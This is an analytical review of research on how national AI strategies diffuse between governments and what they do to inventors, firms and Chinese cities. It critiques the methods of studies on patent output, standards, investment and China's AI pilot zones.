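A similarity between two policies is better evidence of diffusion when it would have been unlikely to arise independently. Mexico once drew up a blacklist of tax havens that included Venezuela, and Venezuela's legislators copied the law so literally that they blacklisted their own country. Most similarities between AI strategies are much weaker evidence. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, an opinion article, presents the similarity between Spain's and Latin America's approaches to AI as a sign of learning between governments, but some of it may come from translation.

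Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with the regional strategies of the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries, and found that national and regional strategies matched most closely in Africa. They suggest that African governments with little AI policy staff used the regional strategy as a template. The EU strategy in the comparison dates from 2025, so it cannot have been a template for Ireland's 2024 strategy. Ireland may have followed the EU's 2018 plan, or the European Commission may have taken ideas from its member states.

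### Did China's plan spread down to the provinces or up from them?

The same question about direction arises in China, where there is much more evidence. The national government published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and 31 provincial-level governments could respond to it. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, collected 580 provincial documents on AI from 2017 to 2022. They counted the national plan as having spread to a province once that province issued a long-term AI plan citing it. By May 2023, 24 provinces had done so, the first in the late summer or autumn of 2017 and Beijing last. The seven that had not included Hebei, Hainan and Tibet.

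To find out which provinces responded, the researchers used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. They ranked the provinces on four conditions: the strength of private AI firms, the strength of AI research, income per head and political influence in Beijing. They converted each rank into a membership score between 0 and 1. A province ranked third or better counts as having the condition, one ranked 27th or worse counts as lacking it, and the midpoint is a rank of 12.5. They scored the outcomes, such as how soon a province issued its plan, in the same way.

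The method then looks for combinations of conditions that are sufficient for the outcome, meaning that provinces with the combination also have the outcome. The main measure of this is the inclusion score. To calculate it, researchers take the smaller of each province's two scores (for the combination and for the outcome), add these up, and divide by the sum of the combination scores. If three provinces score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on the combination and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 on the outcome, inclusion is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3), or 0.94. A score near 1 suggests that the combination is sufficient.

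Two combinations of strengths scored about 0.98 for issuing a plan. One was strong AI research, and the other was strong private firms together with political influence. But 24 of the 30 provinces in the analysis had a plan, so almost any combination would have scored high, and Khanal and colleagues describe the result as trivial.

The results on speed are harder to trust. Khanal and colleagues found that provinces adopted faster when they combined strong firms and political influence with weak research, and named Anhui, Shandong, Fujian and Guangdong as the cases. But by their own figures, Anhui was 18th of the 24 provinces to adopt and Guangdong was 13th. They put Anhui's plan 623 days after the national one, although the two dates they give are more than 1,100 days apart. In a simple correlation, however, stronger provinces took longer to adopt. The researchers' explanation is that weaker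 provinces copy the central plan quickly to show loyalty, whereas stronger ones take time to adapt it. If so, the weaker provinces are adopting through imitation or pressure, but the data are too rough to establish this.

China's national plan mentions national security eight times, while all the provincial plans together mention it four times. The provinces wanted economic growth and were competing with each other for it. Anhui said a main reason for its plan was that other provinces already had one. The provinces' 2020 targets for the core AI industry add up to about 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target of 150 billion. So the provinces did not adopt the national plan's goals unchanged, and some of their activity was probably a response to other provinces rather than to the central government.

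Zeng argues instead that the plan raised existing local initiatives to national level, and traces the earliest provincial AI plans to 2009. This would not be unusual in China, where Wuxi and other cities recruited skilled Chinese workers from abroad to start businesses before the central government made such recruitment a national policy. State policies also become national law in the United States, and *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) models which ones do.

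Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that several provinces had AI policies before 2017, but the documents they study begin in that year, so a province that reissued an old plan with a new reference to Beijing would count as a case of diffusion. Zeng's evidence is also limited, because some of the early plans were only loosely about AI, such as Guangdong's February 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing". Some provinces may also have been following Beijing already, since the central government's Internet Plus plan of 2015 had named AI as one of 11 emerging industries.

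Both accounts may be partly right. Zeng counts 14 provinces with AI plans from 2015 or 2016, and Khanal and colleagues count 24 with plans that cite the national one. At least ten provinces therefore cited the national plan without having issued an AI plan in the two years before it. If the national plan started anything new, it is most likely to be found in these provinces.

To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher could compare each province's plans from before and after July 2017 and classify each measure as new, enlarged or carried over. If the national plan spread to the provinces, those with no earlier plan should have introduced measures that first appeared in the national text, and their AI budgets should have risen faster than before. If it formalised local work, the national text should contain measures that appeared earlier in provincial plans, and spending in the 14 early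 provinces should have followed its earlier trend. Drafts of the national plan, or interviews with its writers, would show whether they had used provincial documents.

### What diffusion does to a comparison

Researchers most often measure what strategies do to developers using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If governments without a strategy react to those that have one, the second group is affected too.

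Imagine two similar countries that each produce 1,000 AI patents a year. One publishes a strategy, and its output rises to 1,100. The other publishes nothing, but its government worries about losing firms and expands its research grants, and output there rises to 1,030. If nothing else has changed, the strategy raised patents in the first country by 10%. A researcher who compares the two countries would subtract the second country's 3% growth and estimate an effect of only about 7%.

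The comparison can also overstate a strategy's effect. If the strategy draws researchers and companies out of the second country, and that country's output falls by 3%, the same comparison shows 13%. Zeng describes Chinese provinces offering tax benefits, cheap rent and subsidies to attract the same AI companies and scarce workers, so part of one province's gain may have been another's loss. Studies of the pilot zones that China set up under the plan have the same problem. It therefore helps to consider which mechanism is likely before interpreting an estimate. Learning and imitation usually make a strategy look weaker than it was. Competition can do the same if the rival responds, but it can make the strategy look stronger if the rival loses researchers and companies without responding.

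A government without an AI strategy may still be making AI policy. Hebei has no long-term plan that cites the national one, yet Khanal and colleagues found nine AI policies there, more than twice as many as in Liaoning, which has such a plan. A study that treated Hebei as a province without AI policy would be mistaken.

The weights from the adoption model can partly correct for this, because they show which countries were most exposed to other governments' strategies. Suppose that comparison countries with close links to the adopters grew by 5% and those with weak links by 1%. The gap suggests that the closely linked countries were reacting to the strategies, and using only the weakly linked ones for comparison would raise the estimate from 7% to 9%. But countries with weak links to the main AI powers also tend to be poorer and to have fewer AI researchers, so they may have grown more slowly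 anyway, and the countries that are otherwise best for comparison are often the most likely to have reacted.

Comparing countries with and without a strategy misses effects that are the same in both groups. If the Canadian and Chinese strategies of 2017 had led every government to spend 10% more on AI research, spending would have grown at the same rate in both groups, and the estimated effect would be zero. Difference-in-differences can measure the advantage of having a strategy when other countries have one, but not the combined effect of all the strategies.

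Diffusion also reduces the amount of independent evidence. If 20 governments adapt the same template in the same two years, a study that treats them as 20 separate experiments will overstate the certainty of its result. Looking only at the first few months after a strategy appears would avoid some of the contamination from other governments' responses, but it could also miss effects on developers, who need time to respond too. Research grants, for example, can take years to turn into papers or patents.

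## Do AI inventors and firms behave differently after a national AI policy?

The broadest study of this question, by Liu and colleagues, covers 42 countries. It found that inventors' output grew more slowly after their country adopted a national AI policy than it did elsewhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies drew inventors into riskier work, but their tables support this less firmly than their text suggests. Also, most of the policies they studied were not strategies.

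### Difference-in-differences in a small example

Suppose AI inventors in countries that adopt a policy file an average of 1.00 patents a year before it and 1.20 afterwards. In the other countries, the average rises from 1.00 to 1.32 over the same period.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change elsewhere from the change among the adopters, which gives 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12 patents. As a ratio, 1.20/1.32 is 0.91, so the adopters' inventors filed more patents than before, but about 9% fewer than they would have if their output had grown as it did elsewhere.

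The 1.32 is a good guide to the counterfactual only if both groups would have changed alike without the policy, which is the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test this directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the policy. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but a shock in the same year as the policy can still break it. If the other countries started paying firms for each patent that year, their output would jump, and the policy would seem to have hurt the adopters even if it had no effect.

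The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in patents or percentages. If the adopters had started at 2.00 patents, growing "as elsewhere" could mean adding 0.32 patents, to reach 2.32, or adding 32%, to reach 2.64. Liu and colleagues used percentages for patent counts.

### When countries adopt in different years

Governments adopted AI policies in different years (staggered adoption), which caused problems for the older version of the method. In a simple example, inventors in two countries would file 1.00 patents a year without a policy. Country A adopts a policy in year 2 and country B in year 3, and the effect grows with time.

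| Patents per inventor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (policy from year 2) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Country B (policy from year 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The older method, a two-way fixed-effects regression, allows each country its own baseline and each year its own shift common to all countries, then estimates a single effect of having a policy. With these numbers, the estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A gains 0.10 and B gains nothing, so the estimated effect is +0.10. Between years 2 and 3, B adopts a policy, and the regression compares it with A, whose policy status did not change. B gains 0.10 and A gains 0.20, so the estimated effect is −0.10. The average is zero, although the policy raised output everywhere it was in force.

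The mistake is using A as a comparison while its own policy is still taking effect. If A had gained even more in year 3, the estimate would have been negative.

A stacked design avoids this by building a separate dataset for each wave of adopters, adding only countries that have not yet adopted or never do, and combining the datasets in one regression. In the example, this keeps the comparison between years 1 and 2 and discards the other. An inventor in a late-adopting country can appear in several datasets, which is why Liu and colleagues have 2.96 million yearly records but 3.9 million observations in their main regressions.

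Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed another repair in 2021. Their estimator computes a separate effect for each wave in each year, again using only countries without a policy as the comparison, and then averages them. If the example included a country C that never adopts and stays at 1.00, the estimator would give the correct effects, which are 0.10 and 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. Without C, there would be no country to compare A and B with in year 3. Both repairs therefore need enough countries without a policy, and those countries must not have reacted to the adopters' policies.

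### How the study of inventors worked

Liu and colleagues used a US patent office dataset that identifies American AI patents to train a program that recognises AI patents filed elsewhere. They counted 1,568,818 AI filings from 2006 to 2019, 455,461 of them from inventors in the United States. They stopped at 2019 so that every patent had at least five years to be cited by later patents, since citations are a common measure of quality.

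The researchers drew on the OECD's policy database, which lists more than 1,000 policies from 69 countries, many of them about innovation in general. They asked the language model GPT-4o ten times whether each one was a national AI policy and kept those that got at least seven yeses. They treat inventors as exposed from the year their country adopted its first such policy, because governments usually followed the first with others.

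Their equation, with the subscripts left out, is:

*Y* = *β* × Policy + *φ* + *λ* + *ε*

*Y* is an outcome for one inventor in one year. Policy is 1 if the inventor's country has adopted a policy by that year and 0 if not, and *β* is the estimated effect of the policy. *φ* is the inventor's baseline, *λ* is a shift shared by all inventors that year, and *ε* is everything else. Each dataset in the stack has its own *φ* and *λ*.

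For counts of patents, the right-hand side (without *ε*) gives the logarithm of the expected number, so *β* has to be converted into a percentage. The estimate for patents per inventor is −0.095, and *e*^−0.095 is 0.909, a relative fall of about 9%. The small example has the same gap, since 1.20/1.32 is also 0.909.

With the baseline *φ*, the regression compares each inventor with the same person in other years. This removes fixed differences in talent or national culture, but not changes that affect a whole country over time, such as the growth of Chinese patenting. Because a policy covers everyone in a country, the certainty of the result depends on the number of countries rather than on the millions of records.

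### What they found, and how they explain it

Citation-weighted output, which gives each patent one point plus one for every citation, fell by 37.5% relative to the comparison countries. Average citations per patent fell by 30%. Both estimates are very uncertain. Based on the published statistics, the 95% interval for citation-weighted output runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 1%. The interval for the number of patents runs from a 15% fall to a 2% fall.

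The share of novel patents, by contrast, rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 26%, and the number of novel patents per inventor rose by 3.4%. Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year is closely similar in meaning.

They offer one explanation for both changes. Many of the policies were meant to fund research that private firms find too risky, and risky research often fails. Their data show that novel patents are risky. Citations vary about seven times as much among the most novel patents as among the least novel, and a novel patent is roughly twice as likely to be among the 0.1% most cited. To rule out other explanations, they argue that ineffective policies would have changed nothing, and that inventors made lazy by public money would have turned to safe, minor inventions.

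They also found some direct evidence in American patents, which must disclose government funding. Funded AI patents were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than unfunded ones, but half a percentage point less likely to be in the top 1% by citations. Agencies chose which projects to fund, so these differences may reflect the kind of researcher who gets a grant.

Liu and colleagues interpret the dip as the start of a J-curve, in which output falls while researchers learn a new technology and later rises above its old path. Citation-based measures recovered over eight years, and by the eighth year adopters produced significantly more patents in the top 1% by citations, but the number of patents had not recovered.

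The recovery in the eighth year is weak evidence for a J-curve. The data end in 2019, so only a country that adopted a policy in 2011 can be observed eight years later, and the United States is the only 2011 adopter that Liu and colleagues list. The comparison group for that year must be places that still had no policy. Seven of the 42 places do not appear in the study's policy tables, and Taiwan files 86% of the AI patents from those seven. If they were the only places without a policy in 2019, the recovery comes mostly from comparing the United States with Taiwan.

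### Does the result survive the checks?

Liu and colleagues ran more checks than most researchers in this field. Adopters and non-adopters followed similar paths in the years before the policies, which makes it unlikely that governments adopted them because inventors were already falling behind. They add that adopting a policy in anticipation of a slump would have required a government to predict the slump exactly, and that governments describe seizing an opportunity in their policy documents, rather than fixing a decline. The relative fall in patents stays between 7% and 9% when the United States, China, or both are excluded. They also assigned adoption years to countries at random, up to 1,000 times, and only about 3% of these random schedules produced a comparable fall.

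The random schedules make it unlikely that the result is due to chance, but they don't show that the policies caused it, because the real schedule wasn't random. The United States and Japan adopted first, followed by Britain, Germany and Australia in 2015, all before China. Anything else that slowed patenting in these countries relative to China in the 2010s would also produce a result that passes the test.

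Other checks are less favourable. The table converts the published estimates to approximate percentages. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Allowing for GDP per head | Callaway and Sant'Anna method | Same test on non-AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of novel patents | +2.8 points | +2.0 points | +1.0 point | not reported |
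| Patents per inventor | −9% | −6% | 0%* | −9%* |
| Citation-weighted patents | −37.5% | −18% | −16% | −33%* |
| Average citations | −30% | −15% | −17% | −36%* |

Controlling for GDP per head halves the fall in citations. With the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator, the fall in the number of patents disappears, although Liu and colleagues write that quantity and quality both declined under this method. They warn that the method required taking logarithms of the counts, which can bias the result. But patents still fell by about 6% when they used logarithms in the stacked design, so logarithms can't fully explain why the fall disappears. The sample might explain it, since the estimate rests on 696,000 records.

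The test on non-AI patents is the most troubling. If AI policies slowed AI patenting, inventors in other fields should have carried on much as before. Liu and colleagues describe the non-AI estimates as much smaller than the AI ones, but in their table the two are about the same size, and the non-AI estimate for average citations is larger. The non-AI estimates fall short of statistical significance only because they are less precise. The proposed explanation is that a slowdown in AI spreads to other fields, which build on it. That might explain a small fall, but hardly one as large as in AI itself. It seems more likely that inventors in the adopting countries were falling behind in every field, for reasons unrelated to AI policy.

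The rise in novelty is more robust because it appears under every method, though the smallest estimate is barely significant. But novelty depends on what everyone else files that year, and only 18% of the average Chinese inventor's patents are novel, compared with 34% for the average American inventor. China was in the comparison group until 2016. As its inventors filed more patents that resembled one another, the novel share in that group would have fallen, making the adopters look more original without any change in what they did. Liu and colleagues report results without China for patent counts but not for novelty.

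The data also appear to cover only years in which an inventor filed at least one AI patent, since there are 855,901 records for 525,833 American inventors, or about 1.6 years each out of 14. A policy that trained thousands of new AI researchers, as many strategies promise to do, would hardly affect an estimate based on changes in the same person's output. After a country adopted a policy, its number of AI inventors fell by about 25% relative to other countries, but the decline had begun earlier, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute it to the policy.

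Research on other industries makes a dip, or at least the absence of a boost, less surprising. Baquié, Huang and colleagues (*Shaping Innovation*, 2026) studied industrial policies around the world and found that on average they did not raise domestic patent applications within four years. The exceptions were policies aimed at sectors such as infant industries and low-carbon technologies. AI might count as an infant industry, so the average result may not apply to it.

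### Were these policies strategies?

Liu and colleagues date the first American AI policy to 2011, when the government launched the National Robotics Initiative, a research funding programme. They justify this by noting that the government's 2016 plan for AI research lists it as an early initiative, and that AI's share of National Science Foundation awards rose from about 7% in 2010 to about 10% in 2012. This is a reasonable case, but the initiative is a tool for implementing policy rather than a strategy.

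Other countries' first policies are just as mixed. Britain's is the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, and Japan's is a computing project. Norway's is a binding law on testing self-driving vehicles. Canada's is a directive on automated decision-making, dated 2016 in the study, so Canadian inventors count as exposed a year before the government published its strategy in 2017. Of the 25 first policies that Liu and colleagues list by country, only about six look like national AI strategies, including those of Finland, Italy and Mexico.

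Separate estimates by type of policy come closer to testing national strategies. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues explain in *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, an earlier draft of the paper, that national AI strategies belong to the OECD category "governance". In the newer version, governance policies had no significant effect on any outcome. Patents per inventor fell by about 2% relative to other countries, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4% to a rise of just under 1%, and the share of novel patents rose by 0.4 percentage points. After policies that provided direct financial support, the novel share rose by 2.4 points and patents per inventor fell by 9%. After policies that built infrastructure, skills and networks, the novel share rose by 3.6 points and patents per inventor fell by 14%.

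So the estimate most relevant to strategies is close to zero. It doesn't isolate the effect of strategies, because the "governance" category also includes coordinating bodies, public consultations and the use of AI in government. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each category, and many governments adopted several kinds of policy at about the same time. The estimate for "governance" can therefore include the effect of a grant programme, and vice versa.

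The same problem affects their results for policies aimed at different groups. Patents per inventor rose by about 10% after policies aimed at firms with fewer than ten employees, while patents were fewer but more novel after policies for universities and research institutes. Each regression covers all of a country's inventors, so it cannot show whether the targeted groups were the ones that changed.

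The study is also limited because its data end before most strategies were published. A country that published one in 2019 contributes at most a few months of data after publication, too little time for research to turn into patents. The study does not cover the period after ChatGPT's release.

The paper also gives two totals for its policies, 120 from 2011 to 2019 in one passage and 188 from 2006 to 2019 in another. The earlier draft gives 188 for 2011 to 2022, so the larger figure probably includes policies from after the study period. The discrepancy hardly affects the main estimate, which uses only the date of each country's first policy, but it matters for the estimates by policy type. The two drafts also describe different ways of finding AI patents outside the United States but report the same number of filings, so at least one of the descriptions must be out of date.

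### Did ethical guidance hold Europe back?

In several European countries, novelty and patent counts both fell, which doesn't fit the idea that inventors filed fewer patents because they took more risks. Across the 25 countries, novelty tended to rise most where patents fell most, but the correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation. Liu and colleagues suspect that guidance and regulation explain the European cases. After policies of this type, the share of novel patents fell by 2.3 percentage points and patents per inventor fell by about 8%. The researchers stress that the policies were meant to promote trustworthy AI rather than restrict it, but think standardised guidance may have limited inventors' freedom to explore.

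Because most of the guidance came from Europe, the regression cannot separate its effect from that of other changes there. The estimates for individual countries don't help much either. Novelty fell in nine European countries, but only Switzerland's fall was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. Novelty rose in Sweden, Norway and Italy, though not significantly.

The dates don't fit well either, because the first policies in these countries were mostly not guidance. The first policy counted for Britain is a research institute, for Germany a strategy for automated driving, and for Spain a plan for language technology. Patent counts did fall significantly in seven of the nine countries, and Liu and colleagues say the decline needs further research.

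### Do AI standards change what firms invest?

*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) examines how firms' spending responds to standards, another form of soft law. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical and ethical standards that firms can generally choose whether to follow. The study measures capital spending and research and development (R&D) using company accounts from 2017 to 2022.

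They expected standards to affect investment in two ways. A firm that doesn't know which of two technologies will win may postpone investing, because it can't easily recover the money if it chooses wrongly. A technical standard removes that uncertainty, so the firm can go ahead. A privacy or ethical standard limits what every AI system may do, which makes investment less attractive.

A correlation between standards and investment would not show whether standards affect investment, since successful firms may also influence standards. Canayaz and Wang therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of standards but has no other connection with investment. They chose membership of the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the 15 seats rotate between countries. Earlier research found that American aid to a country rises by 59% while it holds one of these seats.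 Canayaz and Wang reasoned that countries in rotating seats would also be more helpful on standards committees led by permanent Council members. The only permanent members that lead such committees are the United States, Britain and France.

A rise in the share of committee members on the Council goes with a rise in firms' R&D spending (a coefficient of 24.57) and in the logarithm of the number of standards (14.85). Dividing the first coefficient by the second implies that R&D rises by 1.65% of a firm's assets when the number of standards grows about 2.7-fold, or one unit on the logarithmic scale. The equivalent figure for capital spending is 0.50% of assets. On average, firms in the sample spend 5.3% of their assets on R&D and 4.8% on capital.

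Veldkamp (2024), in a conference discussion also titled *Crafting an AI Compass*, thought the effects looked small. She asked whether firms had invested more in the long run or had only delayed investing while committees wrote the standards, and whether some countries had gained at others' expense. But the effect on R&D is large compared with average spending, which is a reason to ask whether the instrument works.

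These results may not be reliable. A committee group led by the United States had 44 member countries in 2021, and by the coefficient above, one more of them on the Council would mean about 40% more standards the following year. That is hard to believe, because an ISO standard passes through several drafts and votes, and one friendly country can do little to speed them all up. The instrument also varies in only three countries over six years, so any other reason for American firms to invest more in the same years could produce the result. When Canayaz and Wang left out the United States and compared British and French firms with firms in other committee-leading countries, neither effect was significant. However, a similar test on committees led by countries without a permanent seat, such as Germany and Japan, supports the results. It found no effect, as expected if the Council matters only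 for permanent members.

Many of the standards may also not be about AI. Canayaz and Wang collected 5,456 standards from committees that the US standards agency had named as important for AI. Only 16 came from the committee devoted to AI, while 1,771 came from one on industrial data.

The finding most relevant to AI policy, that societal and privacy frameworks discourage investment, is only partly supported statistically. Privacy standards were associated with significantly lower R&D but had no significant effect on capital spending, and ethics and accountability standards had no significant effect on either. The estimated effect of privacy standards on R&D is also implausibly large. A 2.7-fold increase in these standards would cut R&D by an amount equal to 9.4% of assets, which is more than the average firm spends on R&D.

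The estimate for each type of standard is a fraction, and because the instrument is the same for every type, the numerator is always the same rise in R&D (24.57). An estimate of −9.4 therefore implies a denominator of about −2.6. When more committee members sat on the Council, committees published somewhat fewer privacy standards and firms spent more on R&D. This does not show that privacy standards discouraged R&D, because whatever raised R&D in those years would make any type of standard that happened to become rarer look harmful.

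Canayaz and Wang also ran a version with a separate instrument for each committee, which doesn't have this flaw. Standards from the committee on programming languages were associated with more investment, while those from the AI committee were associated with significantly less capital spending and less R&D. The AI committee result is the opposite of the paper's main result, but it is weak evidence because it rests on only 16 standards.

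## What do studies of China's AI pilot zones show?

The effect of an AI policy is easier to isolate by comparing cities within China than by comparing countries, because the cities share a national government, a legal system and a patent office. In February 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology named Beijing as the first AI pilot zone under the 2017 national plan, and by the end of 2021 it had named 18 places. Researchers have since used difference-in-differences to compare firms in those places with firms elsewhere in China. The results are very favourable, but the pilot cities already had strong AI industries and received funding along with the designation.

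### Two programmes with similar names

The science ministry's zones are for "innovation and development". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs separate zones for "innovation and application", which some papers translate as "innovative application". Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in February 2021 that there were eight application zones. Three more in 2022 brought the total to 11, according to the Hunan provincial government's *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022). Ten places have both kinds of zone.

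| Programme | Places |
|---|---|
| Both | Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Jinan, Wuhan, Changsha |
| Development zone only | Hefei, Deqing, Chongqing, Xi'an, Suzhou, Zhengzhou, Shenyang, Harbin |
| Application zone only | Nanjing, Qingdao |

A study of one programme therefore partly measures the effects of the other. Wuhan, for example, has had a development zone since 2020 and an application zone since 2022. Researchers could separate the two programmes' effects by looking at the eight places that have only a development zone, though these include few of China's leading technology cities.

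Some researchers may have confused the programmes. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* (2025) lists Nanjing among the development zones, although Nanjing has only an application zone. If the data follow that list, the study counts Nanjing's firms as exposed to a programme their city never joined.

Sources disagree on the number of pilot zones. A vice-minister of science put it at 17 in Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021), but researchers usually count 18. The difference may be Deqing, which is a county within the city of Huzhou rather than a city itself. Researchers using city-level data have to either count all of Huzhou as a pilot zone or leave Deqing out.

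### What the studies found

Shen and Jin (2026) found that development zones raised firms' technological innovation and their spending on it. They attribute this to better access to skilled people and a wider range of knowledge. The gains were larger for big firms and for firms without a "superstar" inventor.

Several studies look at green innovation. *Artificial Intelligence and Enterprise Green Innovation* (2025) counts the green patents granted to manufacturers on China's stock exchanges. It estimates that a development zone raises the logarithm of the count by 0.197. The paper presents this as a rise of 0.19%, but *e*^0.197 is about 1.22, so the estimate implies roughly 22% more green patents. The study that lists Nanjing instead measures how efficiently firms turn green research into results. It found efficiency gains of 1.7% in the research stage and 1.4% in the output stage. The researchers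 inferred the health benefits from lower pollution and, despite the study's title, did not measure anyone's health.

Other studies use indices for whole cities. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, Luo and Wu (2026) use an index of "new quality productive forces", an official Chinese phrase for growth driven by new technology. The index combines measures of workers, equipment, technology and data, and they found that development zones raised it by at least 5.84%. They also found that the zones worked partly by stimulating innovation, but the evidence for this is weak because new technology is part of the index. *Unlocking Green Growth* (2026) reports that the zones raised cities' green economic efficiency, which compares economic output with the resources used and the pollution produced.

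Patent counts can rise because firms file more trivial patents. Hao and Rui (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation*, therefore compared firms' low-value green patents with their substantive ones. The imbalance toward low-value patents fell notably after cities became application zones. The fall was smaller where managers were short-sighted and larger where the media paid more attention to the firm. This measure is more informative than a patent count, but it covers only green patents.

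*Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* (2026) found that development zones raised firms' scores on an index that combines return on assets with a social responsibility rating.

| Study | Zones | Sample and years | Outcome | Reported change | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Enterprise Green Innovation* | Development | Listed manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Green patents granted | About +22% | Earlier trends, 500 random reassignments, matched firms, extra fixed effects, shorter period |
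| *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* | Development | Firms, 2011–2022 | Efficiency of green research and of its output | +1.7% and +1.4% | Separate results by ownership and industry |
| Luo and Wu | Development | Cities, with zones from 2019 | Index of "new quality productive forces" | At least +5.84% | Separate results by market development and technological strength |
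| *Unlocking Green Growth* | Development | 267 cities, 2007–2023 | Green economic efficiency | Rise | Robustness tests, separate results by region |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* | Development | Listed firms, 2014–2024 | Index of profitability and social responsibility | Rise | Earlier trends, random reassignments, matched firms, methods for staggered adoption |
| Hao and Rui | Application | Listed firms, 2011–2023 | Low-value green patenting | Fall | Newer methods for staggered adoption, robustness tests |

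The three studies of green innovation in the table all found larger effects in private firms than in state-owned ones. The geographic results were less consistent. The effect on green patents was larger in eastern China, the effect on green economic efficiency was larger in inland cities, and Luo and Wu found the largest gains where markets and technology were already strong. These differences could arise because the studies measured different outcomes, but they make it hard to say which cities benefit most from a zone.

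These studies also mostly cover firms that use AI rather than developers who build it. A manufacturer that files more green patents after its city becomes a pilot zone may have bought better software, received a grant or hired more engineers. *Impact of national new generation artificial intelligence innovation and development pilot zones* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to developers by examining whether firms in "future industries" entered the zones. But some of these firms may only have moved from other Chinese cities.

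### How the ministry chose the cities

The selection rules make the parallel trends assumption doubtful. Under the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, applicants needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and related industries worth more than 20 billion yuan. They also needed strong AI research, data centres, an AI plan they had already issued and a special AI fund. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) describes the zones' purpose as expanding the industry where it had "already taken firm root".

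Pilot-zone status therefore partly formalized what these cities were already doing. Suppose that, without any zones, green patents would have grown by 30% in AI-rich cities and 15% elsewhere. A researcher comparing the two groups would attribute a 13% rise to the zones (1.30/1.15 ≈ 1.13), even if the zones had no effect.

The efficiency study defends its design on the grounds that the central government chose the cities, and chose them for their digital strength rather than their green innovation. This makes it unlikely that green innovation caused the choice. But the same researchers argue that digital capability improves green innovation. If they are right, the government chose cities for a trait that affects the outcome, and firms there might have pulled ahead as AI improved even without the pilot zones.

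The ministry wanted zones in every part of the country, not only in the strongest cities. This probably helped Harbin and Shenyang, and it makes the pilot cities more like the others. The study of green patents also allowed for separate trends according to a city's income, industrial structure and administrative rank. These controls are sensible, but they leave out the size of a city's AI industry, which was a condition for selection.

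Checks on trends before the zones were created can't rule out the effects of another shock at about the same time. The pandemic began less than a year after Beijing's designation and may have favoured firms in cities with strong digital industries. Wuhan became a development zone in September 2020, a few months after its lockdown ended, when its firms would have been recovering anyway.

Two of the checks in the green-patent study provide no support for its finding. In the first, the researchers gave every city its own shift in every year (city-by-year fixed effects) and report that the effect remained significant. With those shifts included, the regression can compare only firms in the same city and year. Such firms are either all in a pilot zone or all outside one, so the effect cannot be estimated, and the regression must have differed from its description. In the second, they changed how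 they grouped firms when calculating uncertainty and report that the coefficient stayed positive. Grouping affects the margin of error but not the coefficient, so this result was guaranteed.

Timing is another problem. The study counts patents when they are granted, and an invention patent in China usually takes more than a year to examine, so many of the patents granted in a zone's first year must have come from applications filed before the zone was named. Zhengzhou, Shenyang and Harbin were named pilot zones in mid-November 2021, yet a yearly dataset counts their firms as exposed for all of 2021. Firms' locations are also imprecise, because the sustainability study uses each company's registered address, and a company registered in Beijing may have its laboratories and factories elsewhere.

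### What came with the title

Even a perfect comparison would estimate the combined effect of everything that came with designation. The science ministry told local governments to increase investment in the zones and design favourable policies for them. The zones could also try out their own rules on data, taxation and recruiting skilled workers. Nanjing's municipal government promised subsidies, tax relief, five AI industrial parks and larger computing centres in its 2022 plan for the city's application zone, *南京国家人工智能创新应用先导区建设实施方案*. Some of this money probably went to firms that appear in the studies.

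Shanghai has both kinds of zone. Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026) also lists a municipal AI investment fund, the first provincial-level regulation to promote the industry, and 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power. If Shanghai's firms improve after 2019, a researcher can't tell which of these policies was responsible.

The pilot zones overlap with older programmes by design, because in principle a city could apply only if it already had a national high-tech zone or a national innovation demonstration zone. The demonstration zones also bring favourable policies, and *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) counts 17 of them. If the government expanded these older programmes after 2019, the estimates would include the effect of the expansion.

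The comparison cities also had AI policies. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) identifies 1,343 policies with AI-related keywords in a Chinese legal database for 2016 to 2022, and describes local governments offering cash subsidies and tax relief to firms that adopt AI. Such support in the comparison cities would make the zones look less effective than they were. The way cities were selected as zones biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody has established which bias is larger.

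The programme also changed in September 2020, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology replaced its guidelines and put more emphasis on solving major problems in AI research and commercialisation. Suzhou and Changsha, which joined in 2021, therefore entered a somewhat different programme from the one Beijing had joined, but researchers usually report a single average effect.

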